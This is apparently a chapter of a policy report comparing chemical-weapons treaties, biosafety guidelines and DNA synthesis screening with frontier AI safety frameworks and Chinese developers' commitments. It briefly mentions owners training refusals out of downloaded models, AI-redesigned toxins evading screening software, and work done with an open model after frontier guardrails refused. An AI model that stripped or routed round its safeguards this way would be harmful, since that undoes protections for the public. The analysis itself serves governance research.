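Chemical companies had resisted the Geneva Protocol, but they supported the Convention. By the 1980s gas brought them little income and a bad reputation. Trade associations advised negotiators on how inspectors could work without exposing trade secrets, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. When the US Senate hesitated to ratify the treaty in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost American firms as much as $600 million a year in sales, mainly because of the coming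 ban on Schedule 2 trade. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it came into force. The United States had helped design the Convention, and senators had other reasons to approve it, but this is the clearest case of the trade penalty influencing a reluctant government.

### A taboo, or a poor weapon?

Price attributes the rarity of gas attacks to a taboo rather than to the horror of gas, since armies kept up incendiary bombing, which was at least as horrible. A series of accidents produced the early treaties against gas, and abstaining from it became part of being a "civilized" nation. Commanders who doubted they would ever use gas did not train or equip their forces for it. Historians often list this lack of readiness as a practical reason why armies did not use gas in the Second World War, but Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral opposition had helped cause the lack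 of readiness.

ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, attributes the restraint to gas being a poor weapon for a modern army. A gas mask and protective suit cost about $500, less than a soldier's rifle, and make an enemy's expensive stockpile of gas nearly useless, but they can't stop a one-ton bomb. The strongest armies also win by moving quickly, and lingering gas contaminates ground they want to cross. Gas still has some value to weaker armies fighting each other from fixed positions and to anyone who wants to terrorise civilians, and most gas attacks since 1918 fit that description.

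The best evidence for the taboo comes from strong armies that had a use for gas and little to fear from retaliation. Price and Tannenwald point to the Pacific islands in the Second World War, where Japanese soldiers held out in caves and tunnels and American forces did not gas them. In Vietnam, American troops pumped tear gas into tunnels, so they evidently saw a use for chemicals there, but they did not use lethal agents. Cross (2017) argues in *Long Ignored* that chemical agents are quite useful against insurgents. If so, ACOUP's explanation cannot account for all of this restraint.

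Italy had already ratified the Geneva Protocol when it gassed Ethiopian troops in 1935–36. The Ethiopians had almost no protection against gas, so the utility explanation would predict its use. Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation, whereas Germany had defended gas as humane twenty years earlier. The taboo affected Italy's excuse more than its conduct, and it did little to protect people whom Europeans considered uncivilised.

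Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s had settled into trenches and mass infantry assaults, conditions in which gas is unusually effective. Iraq used more of it than any country had since the First World War, and the Cato Institute notes that other countries barely protested. Iraq did not admit using gas until the war's final year, when it claimed a right of self-defence while endorsing the general ban. Price regards such denials as a sign that the norm had grown stronger, since nobody openly defended gas any more. But the military usefulness of gas again explains the attacks themselves better than the norm does.

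Syria is the hardest case for both the treaty and the taboo. In August 2013, government forces killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, according to CSIS's *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East*. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Convention within weeks, and an international operation removed more than 1,200 tonnes of chemicals, according to War on the Rocks. Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and public outcry was widespread.

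That now looks too hopeful. The government continued its attacks, often with chlorine, an everyday industrial chemical that is on none of the schedules. This was a form of displacement from listed weapons to an unlisted one. The OPCW waited until 2020 to formally hold Syrian forces responsible for attacks in 2017, the first such finding against a member, according to Arms Control Law. Members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. CSIS concludes that the attacks undermined the norm by showing that gas worked. Inspectors made real progress after the government fell in December 2024. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports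 that the United States has halted its funding for such work.

Poisoners need far less of a chemical than armies do. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents from a secret Soviet programme, on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Skripal survived, but the agent later killed a local woman. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile under OPCW supervision a few months before the attack. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, a change that took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the list. The treaty's general definition made its use illegal anyway, but routine inspections could hardly have found such a small quantity.

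Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had no reputation as a civilised state to protect. In 1995 its members released about five litres of sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring about a thousand. ACOUP cites the attack as evidence that gas kills fewer people than one might fear, even in a crowded, enclosed space. The sect had trained chemists and its own plant but still struggled to make and spread the agent well, and this technical difficulty did more to protect Tokyo than the norm against chemical weapons did.

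Military usefulness explains who used gas, and against whom, better than stigma does. But it doesn't fully explain the treaty, because armies have abandoned plenty of disappointing weapons without one, and the Convention also binds countries that might still find gas useful. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* describes taboos, lack of benefit, norms and deterrence as often reinforcing one another, which fits these cases better than stigma or usefulness alone. Stigma made the ban politically attractive, and governments gave up little by agreeing to it because gas had low military value.

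### What moved reluctant governments, and what might move AI developers

Four countries remain outside the Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to OPCW (2025). Israel sends observers to meetings, while North Korea does not formally answer the OPCW's letters. Egypt and other Arab states long tied their position on chemical weapons to Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal. For Israel and Egypt, security concerns have outweighed the loss of access to some chemicals, although that loss may well have mattered to governments that had no strong wish for chemical weapons.

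AI developers would be giving up something much more valuable than gas, since the model they hold back is their product. How much they lose depends on the danger. Hardly any customers need detailed help with nerve agents or pathogens, two of the risks that frontier safety frameworks cover, so a developer can remove much of that knowledge without losing much business. The ability to find flaws in software is harder to separate from programming skill, which customers pay well for, and intelligence agencies also want it. A norm against releasing weapons knowledge is therefore more likely to reach reluctant developers than a norm against releasing hacking ability. It would also be easier to agree on before anyone's income depended on breaking it, as the delegates of 1899 found.

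Hughes's ban was simpler than the one his experts had recommended, because nobody had to argue about whether a particular gas attack had endangered too many civilians. AI frameworks are more like the experts' version, with thresholds that depend on words like "meaningful". A complete ban on open weights would be clear, but it would prevent a great deal of harmless use. The Convention offers a compromise, combining a general rule about purpose with lists that give inspectors numbers to check. An AI agreement could forbid the release of models that give serious help with mass killing, and use test scores or the computing power used in training to decide which models need inspection. Its lists would go out of date faster than the Convention's schedules, which took two years to update for the Novichok agents.

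AI models would be harder to inspect than chemical plants in one respect. A chemical plant leaves residues that an inspector can sample, whereas the result of a capability test depends partly on how skilfully the tester elicits the capability. Inspection would be easier in another respect, because anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, so a developer that lied about the model's abilities would soon risk being contradicted. But nobody can recall a published file, so useful inspection has to happen before release, when the model is a trade secret. Chemical companies also worried about trade secrets, and they accepted inspectors once they had helped to write the confidentiality rules. That precedent is encouraging, although Syria hid bombs from inspectors.

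Outsiders would also do more damage to an AI agreement than they do to the chemical weapons ban. The four states outside the ban do it limited damage because their weapons mostly threaten their own neighbours and citizens. Aum Shinrikyo had to build a factory to make chemical weapons, but a similar group could download an open-weight model from any developer outside an AI agreement.

The trade penalty may be the most useful part of the Convention to copy. It worked partly because the 87 original members included most of the large chemical producers, so an outsider had a lot of trade to lose. It also worked because a government could escape the penalty by joining, and the three-year delay before the Schedule 2 ban gave it time to do so. The computing chips and cloud services that AI developers need would give an AI agreement similar leverage, if the United States and China could agree on terms.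 But existing American controls on chip exports to China are meant to limit China's capabilities, and a Chinese developer cannot escape them by adopting better safety practices.

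## Professional codes and funding rules: laboratory biosafety and gene synthesis

Biologists wrote the first rules on genetic engineering in the mid-1970s, before anyone had been harmed and before legislators knew what to forbid. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA did something similar in 2009. Like today's frontier AI developers, both groups wrote their own rules while the hazard was still largely hypothetical, whereas governments wrote the rules on slave ships and poison gas.

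### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. They usually put this recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of them worried about giving it genes from a tumour virus or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments. The committee had no way to enforce the request, but no one is known to have defied it.

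In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries met at Asilomar in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching precautions to each experiment's estimated risk and continuing to postpone the few experiments that no existing laboratory could contain. Frontier safety frameworks likewise match precautions to estimated risk and call for postponing work that existing safeguards cannot contain.

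The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work of this kind, turned the principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines relied on two barriers, the laboratory and the microbe. Laboratories were divided into four levels, from ordinary ones where staff followed good practice to ones with airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. Researchers could use a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* for low-risk work, but riskier work required a weakened strain, of which no more than one cell in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. For the riskiest permitted work, animal tests had to confirm that weakness.

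A scientist could use a safer strain to make up for a less secure laboratory, or the reverse. Cloning random pieces of monkey or human DNA, which might contain viruses that infect people, required either a level-four laboratory with a weakened strain or a level-three laboratory with a weakened strain that had also passed the animal tests. The guidelines banned a few experiments, such as releasing an engineered organism into the environment.

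NIH soon eased the requirements for *E. coli*, first in 1979, after experiments had produced no harmful effects, and again in 1980 for some work with a strain that about 80% of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Within four years, most laboratories could comply easily. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, had insisted on guidelines instead of a law partly because guidelines are easier to revise. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research that it also funded. His objection is stronger for AI companies, which have much more money at stake in their own rules than NIH did.

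### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

The guidelines took effect at NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, and NIH (1976) expected other American and foreign laboratories to adopt them. A university that broke them could lose its funding, but a company without NIH money did not face that penalty. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, but none became law.

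Companies largely complied anyway. Genentech and Eli Lilly, for example, asked NIH for permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in batches of more than ten litres, although no statute required them to. The National Library of Medicine credits the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies with using their regulatory powers to compel the few private laboratories then in the field to comply. The guidelines as published in the Federal Register (1994) still have a section on voluntary compliance, so companies can't have been under a general legal duty to follow them. But a company that hoped to sell a drug would eventually need the FDA's approval, so it had little reason to antagonise the government.

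Companies also feared local regulation more than the guidelines. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held angry hearings on recombinant DNA and set up its own committee to review experiments. If other cities had done the same, companies would have faced different rules in each. Most of their scientists also came straight from universities and were already in the habit of following the NIH rules.

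Those rules hindered two of the teams racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the material and started again. In 1978 a Harvard team that needed a level-four laboratory took its experiment to Porton Down, a British defence site, where the experiment failed. Genentech and its academic partners won the race by building the insulin gene chemically, a method that the guidelines treated much more leniently. The Harvard team had gone abroad to comply with the rules rather than to escape them, but the rules still favoured the group whose method avoided their most demanding requirements.

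Other countries copied or adapted the guidelines. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. Britain went further in 1978 by legally requiring both companies and universities to notify the authorities of their experiments. It also put trade unionists on its advisory committee because laboratory staff faced the most immediate danger. The four laboratory levels, now known as biosafety levels 1 to 4, became standard around the world. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and has lighter rules for low-risk work.

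The Soviet Union is the worst exception. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and their country adopted similar safety rules. At about the same time, the government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise and used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons. The norm covered accidents in open research and could not restrain a state that secretly intended to cause harm.

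### Did restrictions move research abroad?

The clearest early case of research moving abroad is a 1986 trial in which the Wistar Institute of Philadelphia and an international health agency tested an engineered rabies vaccine on cattle in Azul, Argentina. They did not tell the Argentine government, which stopped the trial when it found out. At the time, lawsuits and regulators were holding up outdoor tests of engineered organisms in the United States. Wistar denied that it had gone to Argentina to avoid American rules and pointed out that rabies was a serious problem in cattle there. The rabies problem is a plausible reason for choosing Argentina, but it doesn't explain why Wistar kept the trial from the government.

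The evidence is weaker for the best-known restrictions, those on research that makes viruses more dangerous. By 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals to withhold the details. In January 2012 about forty leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year. The two papers came out in full during the pause, after the board changed its mind.

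US-funded researchers had to wait a little longer than the others to resume work, until the US government had settled its funding rules. In May 2013 a team under Chen Hualan in Harbin, China, published a study of hybrids of bird and human flu, some of which spread between guinea pigs. The study is weak evidence that US rules displaced research to China, because Chen had signed the pause and already ran one of the world's main bird flu laboratories.

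In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017. It stopped 21 projects at first, but NIH later exempted ten of them. The government also asked privately funded researchers to pause, but it could not require them to.

People most often mention the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China in this connection. It received American money through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, and built hybrids of bat coronaviruses during the pause. NIH had decided that the planned experiments fell outside the restriction. The grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause, so the pause cannot have sent the work to Wuhan. The case better shows how easily a funder can lose sight of research in another country. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth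 had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than expected. None of this settles where the COVID-19 virus came from, which scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute.

Such pauses therefore clearly affected research that American agencies paid for, but nobody has documented large numbers of projects moving to other countries. Smaller shifts would be hard to detect, because scientists who avoid applying for American grants leave no record of doing so. The United States has since tightened its rules again. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* covers the latest policy, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of stricter regulation fear its vague wording will confuse researchers.

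More countries are acquiring the laboratories needed for the most dangerous pathogens. Global BioLabs, a project at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 59 level-four laboratories in 23 countries in 2021, including those under construction or planned. Only about a quarter of those countries scored high on biosafety and biosecurity in the Global Health Security Index, and only three had a national policy for overseeing research that others could misuse. By 2023 the count had reached 69 laboratories in 27 countries, and 51 of those laboratories were operating.

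Governments run most of the laboratories, and many decided to build after outbreaks of SARS, Ebola or COVID-19 because they wanted to diagnose dangerous diseases at home. The figures therefore do not show that laboratories are being built to escape regulation, but they do show that equipment can spread faster than oversight. A government can buy a sealed laboratory from a foreign contractor in a few years, but it needs longer to train inspectors and give them the authority to close the laboratory.

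### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned the experiment as premature and medically unnecessary. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting such embryos but specified no criminal penalty.

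He knew the norm well. He had earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas and worked at Stanford, and he had told several American scientists about his plans. Some of them objected, but none stopped him. In the week of the announcement, a journal published ethical principles for embryo editing that He had co-written, though it later retracted them. A Chinese court found that his team had forged its ethics approval. The case is therefore an example of decoupling by an individual, whose documents conformed to the norm while his conduct violated it.

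The He Jiankui case offers little support for the claim that forbidden science moves to China, though people sometimes cite it as proof. He Jiankui had returned to China in 2012, years before the experiment, and his patients were Chinese couples. The better evidence for a foreign role is the involvement of his former adviser at Rice University, Michael Deem, whose name was on a manuscript about the births.

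A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan, using an existing law against practising medicine without a licence. The scandal then did more to change Chinese law than fifteen years of guidelines had. A 2021 amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and later rules extended ethics review to other fields, including AI.

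Stricter rules in China and the United States may now be pushing embryo editing to other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up that wants to edit embryos, had considered working in countries that allow it, including the United Arab Emirates. If the company does so, it would be a much clearer example of displacement than He Jiankui was.

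### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order resemble AI developers more than university biologists do, because they compete for customers and their safety rules cost them money. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company assembles the molecule and ships it. Most orders are for medicines, crops or basic research. But a virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, and someone with enough skill could build one from ordered DNA without a natural sample.

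Newspapers and scientists exposed the problem in the 2000s. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions the purchase in 2006 of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer. Some of the leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the industry's early efforts as partly an attempt to ensure that any government rules would be well-reasoned.

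Members check both the order and the customer. Software compares the DNA, and the proteins it would produce, with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist decides whether the sequence is dangerous, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also verifies the customer's identity, checks the name against sanctions lists and, for a worrying sequence, asks what the customer wants it for. It refuses orders if it cannot resolve its concerns, reports suspicious ones and keeps records for at least eight years.

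The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, even a small one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union (*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, 2026). Only a few dozen belong to the consortium.

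Companies that screen orders are at a disadvantage to those that don't. Comparing sequences is cheap because free software exists. Checking customers costs more, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance reduced the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without loss of accuracy. The delay may matter more than the cost, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points to the risk of losing customers who want fast delivery and few questions. As DNA gets cheaper, screening takes up a larger share of each sale, which NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* describes as a growing pressure to cut back. These claims are reasonable inferences from costs and don't rest on counts of customers who left.

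Tests of the screening system have gone badly. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Companies replied that the fragments were legal and harmless on their own and that the buyer looked legitimate, which is a fair reason not to count every shipment as a failure. But IFP reports that several unpublished tests involving industry and governments also found current screening inadequate against a determined buyer. IFP's own staff received a short piece of the Ebola virus genome at a shared office without being asked any questions.

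AI has made gene synthesis orders harder to screen. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software missed many toxins that AI tools had redesigned to look unfamiliar. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The update immediately helped suppliers that used it but did not help those that did not screen orders.

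### From a voluntary code to a condition of funding

The American government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it began to require researchers with federal money to buy from suppliers that screened, but suppliers vouched for themselves and chose their own software. A new policy of 5 November 2026 adds verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

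By October 2027, anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The institute will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. After a violation, the researcher's institution can lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

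The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has no obligation to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers the 50-nucleotide threshold a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the new rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards institute will have enough money for all the work. Esvelt and Endy still welcomed the policy as progress.

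Other governments are at different stages, as Mehta and Hopkins and NTI describe:

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they buy from |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with fines of up to 5% of annual revenue; adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
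| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled over other provisions | Private companies too, if it passes |
| China | No national screening policy | Nobody, though some large companies follow the consortium's code |

The Chinese members of the consortium matter most for the question of spread. BGI and Tsingke, two of China's largest suppliers, joined and attest that they screen orders, although their government does not require it. Mehta and Hopkins attribute part of the incentive to customers, since a foreign supplier has to screen orders to sell to researchers with American grants. IFP found one supplier in Germany that had begun to use better screening software for this reason. One supplier is not much evidence, but the mechanism is sound, because Americans buy between 30% and 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. It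 works best on exporters and would have little effect on a Chinese company that sells only to Chinese laboratories.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that a national mandate could also send buyers to cheaper foreign suppliers that don't screen. So far this is conjecture. The paper also identifies a remedy. The rule could be attached to the buyer's grant, because a researcher who has to buy from a certified supplier gains nothing by ordering from abroad.

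The companies increasingly want a law. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, and scientists, technologists and former officials made the same demand in an open letter in June 2026 (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). A firm that already pays for screening has an interest in making its rivals pay too. That doesn't make the proposal bad, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that large companies could not easily use such a law to shut out small ones, because the market is fragmented and screening tools are cheap.

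IFP also modelled how much protection partial screening gives. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% adds almost none, because an attacker can easily buy elsewhere. Protection rises quickly once the share passes 50% or 60%, and IFP set a target of 80%. The result depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. Every order then risks attracting the police, which deters some people from trying.

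Closed AI models could benefit from the same uncertainty, because users do not know which requests the company monitors. It would not help with open-weight models, because everyone knows which ones are available for download, and a single dangerous one would cancel most of the benefit of covering 80% of developers. Benchtop synthesizers are a better comparison for open-weight models because they also put the capability in the customer's hands. However, a manufacturer can build a lock into a synthesizer, whereas the owner of a downloaded model can train its refusals away.

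### What carried the norm, and what AI has

Funders did the most to spread these norms. NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could change laboratory practice by changing its grant terms. Its rules reached companies indirectly, through the people they hired and the approvals they needed. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has comparable power over them. Governments can still set conditions when they buy AI services or provide computing power, and the German supplier's response suggests that a large customer can influence companies outside its jurisdiction.

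Containment became routine through training. Young biologists learned it from their supervisors while learning to do experiments, and took the habit to their next jobs, sometimes in other countries. AI researchers in China and the United States also share teachers, conferences and methods, but testing models for dangerous capabilities is a specialism at a few organisations and isn't part of every student's training. Training also teaches people a norm more reliably than it makes them follow it, as the case of He Jiankui, who trained at Rice and Stanford, illustrates.

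Scientific journals had power over biologists because they could refuse papers, and biologists need publications to build a career. The journals used this power cautiously with the flu papers, which they published in full. AI developers don't need journals, because they can announce a model on their own website and post the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. Those sites could require test results before accepting a powerful model, much as journals require ethics approval, though a large developer could host the file itself.

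Insurers are the weakest of the four. A biotechnology company that ignored the NIH guidelines would have had trouble defending itself after an accident, so its insurer had a reason to care, but there is little evidence that insurance drove compliance. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, which would leave them no reason to demand tests for the excluded risks.

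Biosafety also had an advantage that AI lacks, because a sealed laboratory first protects the scientists working in it. That is why British trade unions wanted a say in the rules. DNA screening protects people outside the company doing it, as AI safeguards mostly do. After seventeen years of a voluntary code, most DNA suppliers still had not joined, and the government with the most buying power concluded that it had to make screening a condition of its funding.

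## Imitation between companies: from the Seoul commitments to DeepSeek's policy

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the four biosafety levels used in biology laboratories. The company promised stronger safeguards at each level and a pause if it could not provide them. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. No law or funder required them to do so. Developers in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China have since published documents that resemble these. In China, at least, imitation is probably only part of the reason.

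### Seoul and its Chinese counterpart

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments had organised. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The signatories included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Emirates, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.AI). MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese, joined later. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

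Not every company that signed the Seoul commitments went on to publish a safety framework. Naver and G42 did, but Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute are not among the twelve companies with frameworks that Bengio and colleagues listed for 2025. The evidence on Z.AI, a Chinese signatory, conflicts. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded Z.AI's framework as published and partly implemented. Bengio and colleagues do not list Z.AI either, so perhaps it had released something that other observers thought too thin to count. Their list also omits Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. DeepSeek had no published framework until December 2026.

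In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised the effort. Zhipu signed both these and the Seoul commitments. The table compares the two documents, mostly following Singer.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
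|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its dangers) | Promised | Promised |
| Openness about what models can and cannot do | Promised | Promised |
| Staff and structures responsible for safety | Promised | Promised |
| Research on risks, and use of AI for global problems | Promised | Promised |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Mainly the protection of unreleased weights | More comprehensive |
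| Open-source models | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | The central promise | No equivalent |
| Action when a model reaches a threshold | Set out in advance; in the extreme case, no development or release | No equivalent |
| A published framework | By February 2025 | No equivalent |

Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. The Chinese companies kept the promises that most large developers could say they were already meeting. They left out the if-then commitment, which might one day stop a product. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy and people to forget its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The companies also added a clause on open-source models. It is vague, but it covers a kind of release that the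 Seoul text does not mention and in which Chinese developers are strongest.

Chinese officials also had a reason to issue a separate document rather than have companies sign the foreign one. According to Singer, governance ideas last longer in Chinese politics if people can trace them to Chinese roots. In 2023 China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the British summit. A domestic copy lets a company adopt a foreign norm without appearing to follow foreigners. French abolitionists in the 1840s had no such option and had to keep their distance from their British allies.

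The alliance returned to the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. Elmgren and colleagues call this a second round and describe DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from it. A reader disputed this in a comment under the article, writing that the document was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first commitments. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of its attitude. Either way, DeepSeek made a general pledge in 2024 and took two years to write down what it would do with a dangerous model.

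### A template from Shanghai

The missing if-then structure reached China through a research institute. At the same conference in July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has red lines, which mark risks that a developer should never accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework. Elmgren and colleagues note that the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Free tools like this probably do more to spread a testing norm than a summit declaration, because an engineer who adopts the software also adopts many of its assumptions about what to measure.

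DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of this framework, according to ChinaTechNews. (The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which also has a version 2.0, is a different document.) The norms therefore probably spread from the American companies to the Seoul text, then to Shanghai, and then to DeepSeek.

Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai framework, worked with Z.AI on guidance for open-weight developers and tested a DeepSeek model at the company's request. Biologists spread containment rules by training one another, and a few specialists who work with several AI companies can evidently spread safety norms in a similar way. But few Chinese organisations could replace Concordia AI if it lost its funding or its access.

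### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI restricted a model's release before either it or DeepSeek had a framework on Bengio and colleagues' list. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company warned that the model was good enough at exploiting flaws to need more testing and stronger controls, and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in environments Z.AI controlled.

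The concern was credible. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns real vulnerabilities into working attacks, only those two scored higher among the models Z.AI tested.

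Z.AI released the weights after the two weeks, as it had said it would. It did not delay the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter version, which it published under the permissive MIT licence as soon as it announced the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models best at exploiting flaws.

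A short delay can still help, because defenders get to use the model before attackers do. Z.AI says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. But security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and customers then have to install the fix. Two weeks is enough time to find flaws but not to fix most of them. Z.AI also set the end date in advance, so the delay was more a head start for defenders than a test that the model could fail. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release.

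Z.AI justified releasing the model anyway by arguing that the world needs an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. The argument has some merit. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the hosting site, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after guardrails had stopped American frontier models from helping. A closed developer's filters can't easily distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

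The episode counts as a weak form of adoption in practice, because a developer of open weights changed a release over a dangerous capability and accepted a small loss. Z.AI was willing to delay the model's hacking ability but not to give it up, as one would expect, since that ability was also a selling point. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, took a related step two months later. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported at the end of October 2026 that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Such limits protect much less if they run as filters on Moonshot's servers than if they are in the weights, because Moonshot also lets people download its models.

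### DeepSeek's three levels

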